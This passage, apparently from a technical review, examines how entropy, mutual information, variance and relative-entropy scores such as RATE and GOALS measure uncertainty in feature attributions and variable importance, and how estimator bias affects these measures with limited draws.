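Their objection about shifts is correct, but the effect is small in their example. They report that the epistemic part rises from 0.04 to 0.08 bits when a uniform distribution moves from the range 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85. Direct integration gives a rise from 0.039 to 0.043 bits. The change is larger near the edge, where the range 0.6–1.0 gives 0.068 bits.

Their claim that mutual information can fail to grow when $Q$ spreads out around the same mean also seems to be wrong. The two distributions in their example have different means, 0.70 and 0.50. For class probabilities, the total entropy depends only on the mean, so spreading $Q$ around the same mean leaves it unchanged. Entropy is concave, so the spread lowers the average conditional entropy. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must grow. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) repeat the claim in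 *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* as one of their reasons for using variance.

In experiments, Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on 1% to 100% of the available data. The aleatoric part should have risen toward a constant as the data grew, but in three of four cases it started high and fell, so it evidently included some epistemic uncertainty. When they reduced images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply while the epistemic part mostly stayed close to zero. Given shapes unlike anything in training, a Laplace approximation assigned nearly all the added uncertainty to the epistemic part, while an ensemble divided it between both. Ensembles of ten networks or fewer are also too small to represent $Q$ well.

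### Which axioms carry over to attributions?

*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) adapts the axioms to real-valued outcomes. No uniform distribution covers an unlimited range, so the paper requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest when the variance of the parameters is infinite. It also requires epistemic uncertainty to be zero only when the parameters are certain. The entropy-based measures fail the first axiom, non-negativity, because differential entropy can be negative. Variance can be zero when the parameters are uncertain, because it detects only disagreement about the mean, so it fails the last requirement.

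Their results for the entropy-based measure do not all apply to mutual information. In the 2025 version, they compute total entropy at the average parameters, which omits the disagreement between the parameters. For Gaussian outcomes with equal noise, the epistemic part is then $\tau^2/2s^2$. In the third row of the earlier table, this gives 50 nats, while the exact mutual information is 2.31 nats.

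The variance between models ignores differences in explainer noise, which is an advantage for attributions. Suppose two equally probable models both have an attribution of 0.30, but the explainer's noise is 0.01 on one and 0.10 on the other. The variance between models is zero, which is right because the models agree. The mutual information between $\hat\phi_j$ and $\theta$ is 0.43 nats, because a result far from 0.30 indicates which model the explainer was querying. The mutual information $I(\hat\phi_j;\phi_j(\theta))$ would be zero here.

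*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) argues for mutual information because it responds to the whole shape of each hypothesis's predictive distribution. This matters for outcomes, since two hypotheses can predict the same mean but different peaks. But each model has only one exact attribution for a given input, so any difference in shape between attribution distributions comes from the explainer's sampling.

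Mutual information satisfies the axiom about shifts if the sampling noise is the same everywhere, because moving every attribution up by 0.10 leaves it unchanged. It satisfies the axiom about spread for class probabilities but not for attributions. For example, a belief split evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 is a spread, around the same mean, of a belief that is uniform from −0.3 to 0.3.

| Belief about $\phi_j$ | Standard deviation | Mutual information at $s = 0.3$ (nats) | Mutual information at $s = 0.01$ (nats) |
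|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 2.71 |
| Either −0.3 or 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

With a noisy explainer, the mutual information is higher for the conflict between two values than for the uniform belief, as it is for the coin. With a precise explainer, it is higher for the uniform belief, because a precise attribution can distinguish between dozens of values in that case and only two in the other, whereas a coin toss can reveal at most one bit about the coin's bias. The objection that mutual information measures conflict instead of ignorance therefore applies to attributions only when the explainer is noisy. Which belief has the higher mutual information depends on how many perturbations the software ran, which seems to me worse than ranking them consistently in either order.

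One of the critique's main objections largely doesn't apply to attributions. A classifier's true aleatoric uncertainty is unknown, so estimates of it also reflect epistemic uncertainty, but the sampling uncertainty of a deployed model's attributions can be estimated directly by rerunning the explainer.

### Variances, scoring rules and the choice of model

*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes using a variance for each class instead of entropy, and reports that these variances satisfy important axioms and compete well with entropy in experiments. Grünefeld and colleagues adopt this approach and say that it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues describe. But in the coin example, variance, like mutual information, assigns more epistemic uncertainty to conflict than to ignorance. When the coin's bias is uniformly distributed, the outcome's variance of 0.25 splits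 into 0.167 aleatoric and 0.083 epistemic. When the coin has either two heads or two tails, all 0.25 is epistemic. Variance is still useful for attributions because it gives an amount of uncertainty for each source, whether or not ignorance should count as more epistemic uncertainty than conflict.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) shows how the two approaches are related. A proper scoring rule penalises forecasts in such a way that forecasters minimise their average penalty by reporting honest probabilities. One such rule is the log loss, minus the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Mutual information is the expected reduction in log loss from learning the true $\theta$ before making the forecast. Replacing log loss with another proper scoring rule gives a different measure of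 uncertainty.

Scoring forecasts by squared error gives the variance split again. Without knowing $\theta$, the best forecast of $\hat\phi_j$ has an expected squared error of $\tau^2+s^2$. Knowing $\theta$ reduces this by $\tau^2$, to $s^2$. Choosing between mutual information and variance therefore means choosing between log loss and squared error as the penalty. Log loss can fall without limit as accurate forecasts become more precise, which is why an exact explainer makes the mutual information infinite. Squared error cannot fall below zero, and it suits a user who cares how far the attribution is from the truth.

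If the user only wants to know the sign of an attribution, the natural loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. With an attribution of 0.02 ± 0.05, the best guess is wrong 34% of the time. Knowing the exact attribution would remove that error, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.34. For 0.30 ± 0.05, it is practically zero. Hofman and colleagues make the same distinction for predictions, where the best decision is certain although the outcome is not if every plausible model gives the positive class a probability above one half. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) extends scoring rules to several real-valued outcomes at once, using a kernel that determines, for example, how much extreme values count.

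Another alternative keeps the log loss and compares pairs of models. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) treats the standard split as one of nine measures that approximate the cross-entropy between the predictions of the model in use and those of the true model. Cross-entropy is the expected log loss when outcomes come from one distribution and forecasts from another. The nine measures differ in which model makes the prediction and how they approximate the true model. One of them replaces mutual information with the average relative entropy between two random draws from the posterior. For the Gaussian attribution, this equals $\tau^2/s^2$, which is 1 nat in the first row of the earlier table and 100 nats in the third. It is still a ratio, and it grows even faster than mutual information as the explainer improves.

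The paper's more useful idea for attributions is that the measure should fit the model that makes the prediction. If a lender has to explain why its deployed model refused an applicant, that model is fixed and only sampling uncertainty matters. Model uncertainty matters when the attribution should describe something beyond the model, such as how glucose relates to diabetes in patients.

Mutual information works better with a discrete answer, for the same reasons as entropy does. Suppose an explainer ranks glucose first in 90% of runs on one model and 20% of runs on another, and the two models are equally probable. The entropy of the reported top feature is 0.99 bits, of which 0.60 come from sampling and 0.40 from the choice of model (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). If glucose is truly the top feature for the first model but not the second, the part from the choice of model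 rises to one bit with unlimited perturbations. Sampling noise can therefore hide some of the disagreement between models, but the limit of this part is finite and equals the entropy of the correct answer.

### Mutual information between an input and its explanation

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, use mutual information for a different purpose. They study explanations of image classifiers that average the absolute gradient of the output over many altered copies of an image $x$. They define the "explanation certainty" of the result $z$ as the probability $\Pr(x \mid z)$ of the image given its explanation, and argue that

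$$\Pr(x \mid z) \ge \exp\big(I(x;z) - H(x)\big) = \exp\big(-H(x \mid z)\big).$$

Maximising the mutual information should then make explanations more trustworthy.

The derivation treats pixels as independent and replaces the log of the probability with an integral of $\log p(x \mid z)$ over all pixel values. It then uses Hölder's inequality to claim that

$$\iint \log p(x \mid z)\,dx\,dz \;\ge\; \iint p(x,z)\log p(x \mid z)\,dx\,dz.$$

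If pixel values and explanations both range from 0 to 1, the inequality is reversed. The average of a log is at most the log of the average, so the left side is at most $\log 1 = 0$. The right side is minus the differential entropy of a quantity confined to an interval of length one. That entropy is at most 0, so the right side is never negative. For example, if $p(x \mid z)$ is 1.5 on half of the interval and 0.5 on the other half, the left side is −0.144 and the right side is 0.131.

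The same property of logs does give a weaker result: the average of $p(x \mid z)$ over random pairs of images and explanations is at least $\exp(-H(x \mid z))$. This does not bound the probability of any particular image, which can be far below the average.

Luo and colleagues next look for the best way to alter the image. They assume that the explanation from an average of gradients has no more mutual information with the image than the individual gradients have on average. They justify this by the convexity of mutual information, but mutual information is convex in the conditional distribution of $z$ given $x$, and averaging two measurements isn't the same as mixing their distributions. For example, if two measurements of a Gaussian $x$ have independent noise with the same variance as $x$, each has a mutual information of $\tfrac12\ln 2 = 0.35$ nats with $x$. Their average has half the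 noise variance, which raises the mutual information to $\tfrac12\ln 3 = 0.55$ nats. They then conclude that the altered copies should follow the distribution of natural images, but no step in the derivation establishes this.

Luo and colleagues propose a method that sets about 70% of the pixels to zero at random. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it scored higher than integrated gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the image, for every network tested. But the score was the mutual information between image and explanation, so the experiment shows that the method increases this quantity. It did not test whether the explanations describe the classifier better.

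An explanation can score high and still be useless. An explainer that returned the image itself would have the maximum mutual information and a certainty of one, whatever the classifier did. Mutual information can also be zero when there is no uncertainty about the explanation. A linear model's gradient is the same for every image, so it carries no information about which image produced it, even though the explainer has calculated it exactly.

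## Can relative entropy rank features whose effects are uncertain?

Relative entropy can also compare two distributions derived from the same posterior, and geneticists have used this comparison to rank thousands of features. *Variable Prioritization in Nonlinear Black Box Methods* (Crawford, Flaxman and colleagues, 2018) calls its measure RATE, short for "relative centrality". The features are genetic variants and the outcome is a trait such as body weight. A variant scores highly if fixing its effect at zero would greatly change the posterior for the effects of all the other variants. Unlike the attributions $\phi_j$, which describe a single prediction, these effects describe a whole data set.

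### From a fitted function to effect sizes

A linear regression has one coefficient per feature. A kernel model, such as a Gaussian process, instead predicts with a weighted sum that has one weight per training example, so it contains no coefficient for glucose. Crawford, Wood and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Approximate Kernel Regression with Variable Selection*, filled this gap with an "effect size analogue", and the RATE paper uses a general version of it:

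$$\beta = X^{\dagger} f.$$

Here $f$ contains the model's fitted values for the $n$ training examples, $X$ contains their $J$ features, and $X^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$, so $\beta$ contains the least-squares coefficients from regressing the model's predictions on the features. If the four combinations of glucose and BMI in the diabetes example are equally common, the effects are 0.30 and 0.20. Each posterior draw of $f$ gives one draw of $\beta$, and if $f$ is Gaussian, so is $\beta$.

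With more examples than features, this projection keeps only the part of the function that is linear in the features. A feature that raises the risk equally at very low and very high values can have an effect of zero. With at least as many features as examples, a linear function can usually reproduce every fitted value, so the projection loses nothing on the training data. But many sets of coefficients then fit equally well, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares.

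### Fixing one effect at zero

Write $\beta_{-j}$ for all the effects except $\beta_j$. RATE computes the relative entropy

$$K_j = D\big(p(\beta_{-j}) \,\|\, p(\beta_{-j} \mid \beta_j = 0)\big)$$

for every feature and divides each result by the total, $\mathrm{RATE}_j = K_j / \sum_k K_k$. The scores add up to one. If all features were equally important, each would score $1/J$, so Crawford and colleagues treat a score above $1/J$ as significant.

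For a Gaussian posterior, their closed form simplifies to

$$K_j = \tfrac12\left[\ln(1-R_j^2) + \frac{R_j^2\,(1+t_j^2)}{1-R_j^2}\right].$$

The score therefore depends on two numbers per feature. One is $t_j$, the effect's posterior mean divided by its posterior standard deviation. The other is $R_j^2$, the share of the posterior variance of $\beta_j$ that the other effects can predict linearly. With two features, $R_j^2$ is the squared correlation between their effects.

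Suppose two effects have a correlation of 0.5, with $t_1 = 3$ and $t_2 = 0.5$. Fixing the first effect at zero moves the mean of the second by 1.5 standard deviations and narrows its distribution by 13%, which gives a divergence of 1.52 nats. Fixing the second at zero moves the mean of the first by 0.25 standard deviations, which gives 0.06 nats. The first feature scores 1.52/1.59 = 0.96, above the threshold of 0.5, and the second scores 0.04, below it.

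The mutual information between the two effects, $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.25) = 0.14$ nats, cannot rank them, because it is the same in both directions. With more features, the mutual information between $\beta_j$ and the rest is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-R_j^2)$, which can differ between features but does not depend on the means. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2020) explains that mutual information averages over all plausible values of $\beta_j$, whereas RATE uses only $\beta_j = 0$. RATE also reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence. With mutual information's order, the divergences at zero would be 1.14 and 0.05 nats, and the first feature would still score 0.96.

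### Importance, correlation and uncertainty

If the correlation is zero, fixing one effect does not change the distribution of the other. Both divergences are then zero, however large the effects are, and the scores become 0/0. A divergence of zero means that a variant's effect is independent of the other effects in the posterior. Crawford and colleagues instead interpret it as meaning that the variant is "not a key explanatory variable relative to others". The table shows how much these two interpretations can differ.

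| Mean ÷ standard deviation ($t_j$) | $R_j^2$ | Probability that the effect is positive | Divergence $K_j$ (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 99.9% | 1.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 69% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 50% | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 99.9% | 20.5 | 0.83 |

RATE can reject the only feature with a clear effect. For example, a model might have three features, two with effects centred on zero and a correlation of 0.9 between them, and a third with an independent effect three standard deviations above zero. RATE selects the first two features, which have no known effect, because they score 0.5 each, above the threshold of 0.33. It rejects the third because it scores zero.

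RATE scores don't measure the size of an effect. Rescaling a feature changes neither $t_j$ nor $R_j^2$, so RATE avoids the dependence on units that affects differential entropy. But an effect of 0.0003 ± 0.0001 gets the same divergence as one of 0.3 ± 0.1 if their $R_j^2$ values are equal. For the same reason, RATE isn't very useful for single predictions of a linear model. Each attribution is a fixed multiple of the effect, so a patient 50 glucose units above average and one 10 units above would get identical scores.

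A RATE score of 0.96 also doesn't mean there is a 96% probability that the first effect is larger. In the two-feature case, that probability is 99.4% if both effects have the same standard deviation. If the second effect's standard deviation is ten times the first's, the probability falls to 42%, while the RATE score stays at 0.96.

RATE uses the uncertainty of the effects without reporting how large it is. Four times as much training data would typically halve both standard deviations, which doubles $t_1$ and $t_2$. If the correlation stays the same, the first divergence rises from 1.52 to 6.02 nats, but its score rises only from 0.96 to 0.97. A user who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the second effect is 0.5 or 1 standard deviation from zero.

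*Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees* (Deng, Coker and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's importance as the average squared slope of the model in that feature, and reports uncertainty directly as the posterior probability that this importance exceeds a threshold. In a linear model, the importance is the squared coefficient, so a threshold of 0.01 requires the coefficient to be more than 0.1 from zero. The probability of this is above 99.9% for a coefficient of 0.30 ± 0.05 and about 6% for one of 0.02 ± 0.05. Neither probability depends on correlations with other effects.

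### The genetic experiments

Crawford and colleagues first simulated 2,000 individuals with 25 independent genetic variants, three of which influenced the trait. They fitted a Gaussian process, and RATE ranked those three highest. They then fixed the top effect at zero, recomputed the scores and repeated the procedure until the remaining variants scored about the same. Repeating it helps because one dominant feature can push the score of a weaker but real one below $1/J$.

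RATE probably succeeds with independent variants because of small chance correlations, since fully independent effects should have no divergence. When $R_j^2$ is small and similar for every variant, $K_j$ is approximately $R_j^2 t_j^2/2$, so the ranking follows $t_j^2$. Ranking the variants by $|t_j|$ would then give nearly the same order without computing relative entropy.

The main simulations used the real genotypes of 2,938 people at 5,747 positions on chromosome 22. In each of 100 data sets, 30 randomly chosen variants influenced the trait and genetic effects explained 30% of its variance. Without differences between subpopulations, testing one variant at a time worked best. RATE ranked the variants better than its competitors when such differences explained another 30% of the variance. In that setting, the rules for declaring a variant significant found the following shares of the true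 variants:

| Selection rule | Half the genetic signal from interactions | No interactions |
|---|---|---|
| RATE above $1/J$ | 72% | 78% |
| Single-variant tests, corrected for multiple testing | 32% | 46% |
| Bayesian variable selection, probability above 0.5 | 24% | 37% |

These percentages partly reflect how lenient each rule is. The correction for multiple testing limits the chance of even one false positive, while $1/J$ is the average score. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one feature will exceed the average, even if the trait is pure noise. The comparison of rankings is better evidence for RATE because it covers true and false positives at every threshold.

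The same caution applies to the results for *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant. In data on 403 plants and 524 markers, RATE selected 165 markers for one chemical trait and the single-variant tests selected 99. Linear regressions explained 57% of the variance with RATE's markers and 45% with the others, but adding markers to a regression never lowers the variance explained in the same data. For two other traits, the methods selected similar numbers of markers and the gap nearly disappeared. RATE explained 68.6% with 64 markers and the single-variant tests 67.5% with 61 for one trait, and RATE explained 56.9% with 96 markers and the tests 56.6% with 98 for the other.

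In data on about 2,000 mice and 10,000 variants, RATE highlighted several regions that earlier research had linked to the traits, including the region of *Ath-1*, a gene that affects cholesterol. This overlap supports both the fitted model and RATE, but doesn't show how many of the other selected variants were false positives.

All three real sets of genotypes have more variants than individuals, so the effects lie in a space of at most $n$ dimensions and their joint posterior has no density. The other effects usually determine $\beta_j$, so $R_j^2 = 1$ and the exact divergence is infinite. It is also infinite for Shapley values with a known total. The RATE software uses low-rank matrix factorisations, so its finite scores in such cases must depend partly on the numerical approximation.

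Researchers have since applied RATE beyond genetics. *A statistical pipeline for identifying physical features that differentiate classes of 3D shapes* (Wang, Sudijono and colleagues, 2021) presents SINATRA, a method for finding the parts of a surface that distinguish two groups of scanned objects. According to the lcrawlab software documentation, SINATRA fits a Gaussian process classifier to summaries of the shapes and then ranks those summaries with RATE. *A topological data analytic approach for discovering biophysical signatures in protein dynamics* (2022) extends the method to simulations of moving proteins, for example to locate the structural differences between a normal protein and a mutant.

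### Neural networks

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues adapted RATE to neural networks in which only the last layer's weights have a posterior. That posterior is Gaussian, so the fitted values and effects are Gaussian too. The researchers replaced the least-squares coefficients with the covariance between each feature and the fitted values, because least squares is unstable when features are nearly identical, as neighbouring pixels often are.

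The covariance is more stable, but it gives nearly identical features nearly identical effects, with a posterior correlation close to one. High correlation inflates the divergence. At $t_j = 3$, the divergence rises from 1.52 to 20.5 nats as the correlation goes from 0.5 to 0.9 (last row of the earlier table). A feature can therefore gain importance because the data contain a near copy of it. A feature that the network doesn't use can also get credit for correlating with one that it uses, as in GP-SHAP.

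To save computation, the paper keeps only the part of the divergence that depends on the mean, $R_j^2 t_j^2 / 2(1-R_j^2)$. In the two-feature case, this part is 1.5 and 0.04 nats. In the three-feature example, it is zero for every feature, so the two without a known effect no longer get credit, but the third still gets none. The paper claims that RATE would still identify an important feature that does not covary with the others. But if that feature's effect is uncorrelated with the other effects in the posterior, the paper's formula gives it a divergence of zero.

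The simulations had 100 features, of which 30 mattered, and 25 data sets for each setting. For comparison, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues trained tree-based models to imitate the network and used those models' importance scores. With 10,000 examples and a continuous outcome, the median area under the curve was 0.90 for RATE, 0.94 for gradient boosting and 0.68 for a random forest. With 30,000 examples and a yes-or-no outcome, the figures were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.69. RATE was about a hundred times faster than gradient boosting when the time to tune gradient boosting was included. But the network's last hidden layer had only 16 units, so the posterior for the 100 effects had at most 16 dimensions, and the exact divergences would again be infinite.

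The researchers tested the rankings on real data by shuffling the highest-ranked features first and measuring how quickly the network's accuracy fell. Averages of ordinary gradient-based attributions identified the important pixels better than RATE did when the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones. RATE was one of the three best methods for telling odd digits from even ones, and it did about as well as gradient boosting on 50,000 film reviews, where the features were 1,000 common words.

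### A simpler local and global score

RATE's first author and two colleagues proposed a replacement in *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford, 2023). They object that RATE is slow, gives no scores for individuals and misses effects that a linear projection cannot represent. They also argue that $1/J$ approaches zero as features are added, so that every feature eventually counts as important. That last objection is wrong as stated, because the scores always average exactly $1/J$ and so can never all exceed it.

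Their method, GOALS, adds a constant $\xi$ to one feature and records the change in the model's output for each individual $i$:

$$\delta_i^{(j)} = f(x_i) - f(x_i + \xi e_j),$$

where $e_j$ is one for feature $j$ and zero elsewhere. The individual changes are the local scores, and their average is the global score. If the shift returns a feature to its reference value, the local score is the feature's marginal contribution when it joins last. For the diabetes patient, this gives 0.40 for glucose and 0.30 for BMI, which add up to 0.70 instead of 0.50 because both include the whole interaction.

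Winn-Nuñez and colleagues derive a joint Gaussian posterior for the local scores of a Gaussian process, but use only its mean to save computation. GOALS therefore gives a feature with an independent effect its full credit, but its ranking does not account for uncertainty. They suggest that future work could set a significance threshold using the posterior variances or the probability that a score has the wrong sign.

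In 100 simulated data sets per scenario, each with 2,000 individuals and 25 features, GOALS and RATE performed similarly when the important features had effects of their own as well as interactions. GOALS did better when some features acted only through interactions, though it had slightly more false discoveries. This advantage is hard to explain from its definition. If the output is the product of two independent features centred on zero, raising one of them increases the output for half the population and decreases it for the other half, so the global score should be close to zero, although the local scores would still show the effect.

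On the chromosome 22 genotypes, GOALS ranked the true variants about as well as RATE and the single-variant tests, and better than the five other methods. With 500 features and 1,000 individuals, GOALS took one second, compared with 60 seconds for RATE.

The two methods can produce substantially different rankings from the same fitted function. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues applied both to data on 10,227 variants in 1,814 mice. The methods shared nine of their top ten variants for the percentage of one type of immune cell, but only three for body weight. More data would not necessarily make the rankings agree, because one method ranks features by the average change in the output and the other by the divergence between distributions of effects. The local scores for cholesterol also varied between cages, possibly because the mice had different access to food and water. RATE gives each variant a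 single score, so it cannot show such differences.

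## How well can these quantities be estimated from limited data?

The entropies and mutual informations so far mostly came from distributions with known formulas. But an analyst usually has only a list of draws and must estimate these quantities from it. Three sample sizes affect the estimates in different ways.

The number of training examples $n$ determines the width of the exact posterior, so increasing it changes the quantity being estimated. The number of perturbations $N$ determines how much noise the explainer adds to each draw. The number of posterior draws $M$ determines how accurately the resulting attributions describe the distribution they came from. Suppose the exact attributions of the plausible models have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the explainer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. As $M$ grows, the estimated entropy approaches that of a distribution with a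 standard deviation of 0.058, which overstates the model uncertainty by 0.15 nats. Only increasing $N$ can remove this excess.

Taking more draws doesn't correct a poor posterior. If the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.05 but the software's approximation has one of 0.01, the entropy should be −1.58 nats, but the software's draws will give about −3.19. Ten draws estimate that wrong value to within about 0.25 nats and 10,000 draws to within 0.007, so the error bars shrink but the estimate stays wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) makes the same point about predictions, stating that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

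Model uncertainty can also be underestimated when each posterior draw is itself an average. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compared random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and found that forests with more trees disagreed less with each other. If each tree's attribution varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average attribution across a forest of 100 trees would have a standard deviation of 0.005. An analyst who treated each forest as one posterior draw would find almost no model uncertainty, however many forests they trained. The paper suggests that large neural networks may behave similarly.

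### Counting answers

The simplest case is a question with $K$ possible answers, such as which of ten features has the largest attribution. The plug-in estimator takes the share $\hat p_k$ of draws that give each answer and puts it into the entropy formula, $\hat H = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k$. Its average is too low, and a rearrangement shows by how much:

$$\hat H = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln p_k \;-\; D(\hat p \,\|\, p).$$

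The shares are right on average, so the first term averages to the true entropy $H$. The relative entropy is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the result. When the shares are close to the true probabilities, $D(\hat p\,\|\,p) \approx \tfrac12\sum_k (\hat p_k - p_k)^2/p_k$. The variance of $\hat p_k$ is $p_k(1-p_k)/M$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] - H \approx -\frac{1}{2M}\sum_k (1-p_k) = -\frac{K-1}{2M}.$$

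*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the bias this way. With ten equally likely top features and ten draws, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.45 nats out of a possible 2.30. This is slightly too low, because ten draws are too few for the approximation. Summing over all possible counts gives a shortfall of 0.53 nats, so the average estimate is 1.77. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, proves that the shortfall cannot exceed $\ln\big(1+(K-1)/M\big)$, which is 0.64 nats here.

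The Miller-Madow correction adds $(\hat K-1)/2M$ to the entropy estimate, where $\hat K$ is the number of different top-ranked features observed in $M$ draws. Ten draws from ten equally likely features contain only 6.5 different features on average, so the correction adds 0.28 nats and the estimate is still 0.26 nats too low. Using the full $K=10$ would add 0.45 nats, but it would add the same amount when one feature always ranks first and the true entropy is zero.

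The jackknife recomputes the estimate with each draw left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. In this example it averages 2.26 nats, close to the true value, but individual estimates can be far off. If all ten draws name different features, it returns 3.25 nats, above the maximum of 2.30. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes several other corrections, including one that estimates how much probability belongs to answers that have not appeared.

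Suppose glucose is the top feature in all ten draws. The plug-in, Miller-Madow and jackknife estimates of the entropy are then all zero, and resampling the draws gives an error bar of zero width. Yet even if there were a 26% chance of a feature other than glucose being on top, glucose would still be the top feature in all ten draws about 5% of the time. With that 26% spread evenly over nine other features, the entropy would be 1.14 nats.

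One of Paninski's main findings is that error bars can mislead when the number of draws and the number of answers, $K$, grow together. With as many draws as answers, all equally likely, the bias of the plug-in estimate settles at −0.57 nats while its variance shrinks to zero, so the error bars narrow around a wrong value. The Miller-Madow and jackknife estimates remain biased here too. If the number of draws grows more slowly than $K^a$ for some $a < 1$, no estimator can converge to the true value for every distribution.

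The entropy of a full ranking can't be estimated by counting sampled orders unless the posterior is limited to a few orders. Ten features have 3.6 million possible orders and a maximum entropy of 15.1 nats, but a plug-in estimate from a thousand draws can't exceed $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats. If every draw produces a different order, the Miller-Madow correction adds 0.5 nats and the jackknife adds 1, so both corrected estimates are still far below the maximum.

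### Mutual information from counts

For two variables with $r$ and $s$ possible values, mutual information is $H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$. The joint table has $rs$ cells, so its entropy has the largest downward bias, and it enters with a minus sign. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) adds the three biases:

$$-\frac{r-1}{2M}-\frac{s-1}{2M}+\frac{rs-1}{2M} = \frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2M}.$$

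Two independent attributions sorted into ten bins each will appear to share about $81/200 = 0.41$ nats of information after 100 draws. The exact average is 0.48 nats if all bins are equally likely, because one draw per cell is too few for the approximation that gives 0.41 to be accurate. Two Gaussian attributions would need a correlation of about 0.75 to share 0.41 nats, so an analyst could easily mistake this bias for a strong relationship.

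The plug-in estimate of mutual information isn't always biased upward, as Paninski points out. The bias formula assumes that every cell of the table has nonzero probability. If an exact explainer makes the top feature a function of the model, most cells have zero probability and the mutual information equals the entropy of the top feature. The plug-in estimate is then too low, by 0.045 nats for ten features and 100 draws.

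Subtracting the bias works only when the bias is small. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied four corrections to tables from trained networks. In the best-sampled group, the Miller-Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training seeds. In a poorly sampled group, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Those negative estimates are visibly wrong, but the other corrections gave plausible numbers in the same conditions, which the paper describes as failing silently.

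Estimates of the split between sampling and model uncertainty are also biased when data are limited. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that a conditional entropy has a larger bias than the total because each condition has only some of the data. Here, each condition is a model, and its data are repeated runs of the explainer. Suppose every model ranks glucose first in half of its runs and BMI first in the other half. The models agree, so the mutual information between the model and the reported top feature is zero. With two runs per model, the results match half the time, giving an estimated entropy of zero, and differ half the time, giving 0.69 nats. The average is 0.35 nats instead of 0.69, so the estimated mutual information is 0.35 nats instead of zero. Adding more models doesn't help, because the bias depends on the number of runs per model. The variance split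 described earlier has no such bias with two runs per model.

### Small ensembles

An ensemble of classifiers avoids part of this difficulty because each member outputs its probabilities, so its entropy can be computed exactly. Only the average prediction has to be estimated. Because entropy is concave, averaging over a few members tends to make the entropy of the average prediction, and therefore the mutual information, too low. For two binned independent variables, the estimated mutual information is instead biased too high. When the members disagree only slightly, mutual information is nearly proportional to the variance between them, and $M$ members give on average $(M-1)/M$ of the true value, which is 80% for five members.

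*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) examines which uncertainty values a small ensemble can produce. The ensemble's mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or classes, whichever is smaller. If every member predicts one class with certainty, the entropy of their averaged prediction depends only on how the members divide among the classes, so only a few values are possible. This happens for attributions when the explainer is exact, because each model then has one top feature with certainty. Five models can split in seven ways (all agreeing, four against one, and so on), so the estimated entropy can only be 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 or 1.61 nats.

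The possible values of the aleatoric and epistemic parts are restricted even when the ensemble members are nearly certain. With two members and two classes, if one member is certain and the other is almost certain, the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part over much of the range near zero. Christensen and colleagues argue that this partly explains why estimates of epistemic uncertainty shrink as networks grow, since larger networks make more confident predictions. In their experiments on small photographs, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest network and rose with more ensemble members. They used the jackknife to reduce the bias.

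### Continuous attributions

If the posterior for an attribution is roughly Gaussian, the analyst can compute the standard deviation $s$ of the draws and put it into $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e s^2)$. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, give the error of this estimate. For one attribution, the bias is

$$\tfrac12\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac{M-1}{2}\right)-\ln\!\left(\tfrac{M-1}{2}\right)\right],$$

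where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth function slightly below the logarithm. With ten draws the bias is −0.06 nats, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.25 nats. Because entropy is a constant plus $\ln\sigma$, an error of 0.25 nats means that the estimated standard deviation is off by a factor of about 1.28. Comparing two attributions with ten draws each cancels the bias but adds the variances. One must have roughly twice the standard deviation of the other before the difference is clear.

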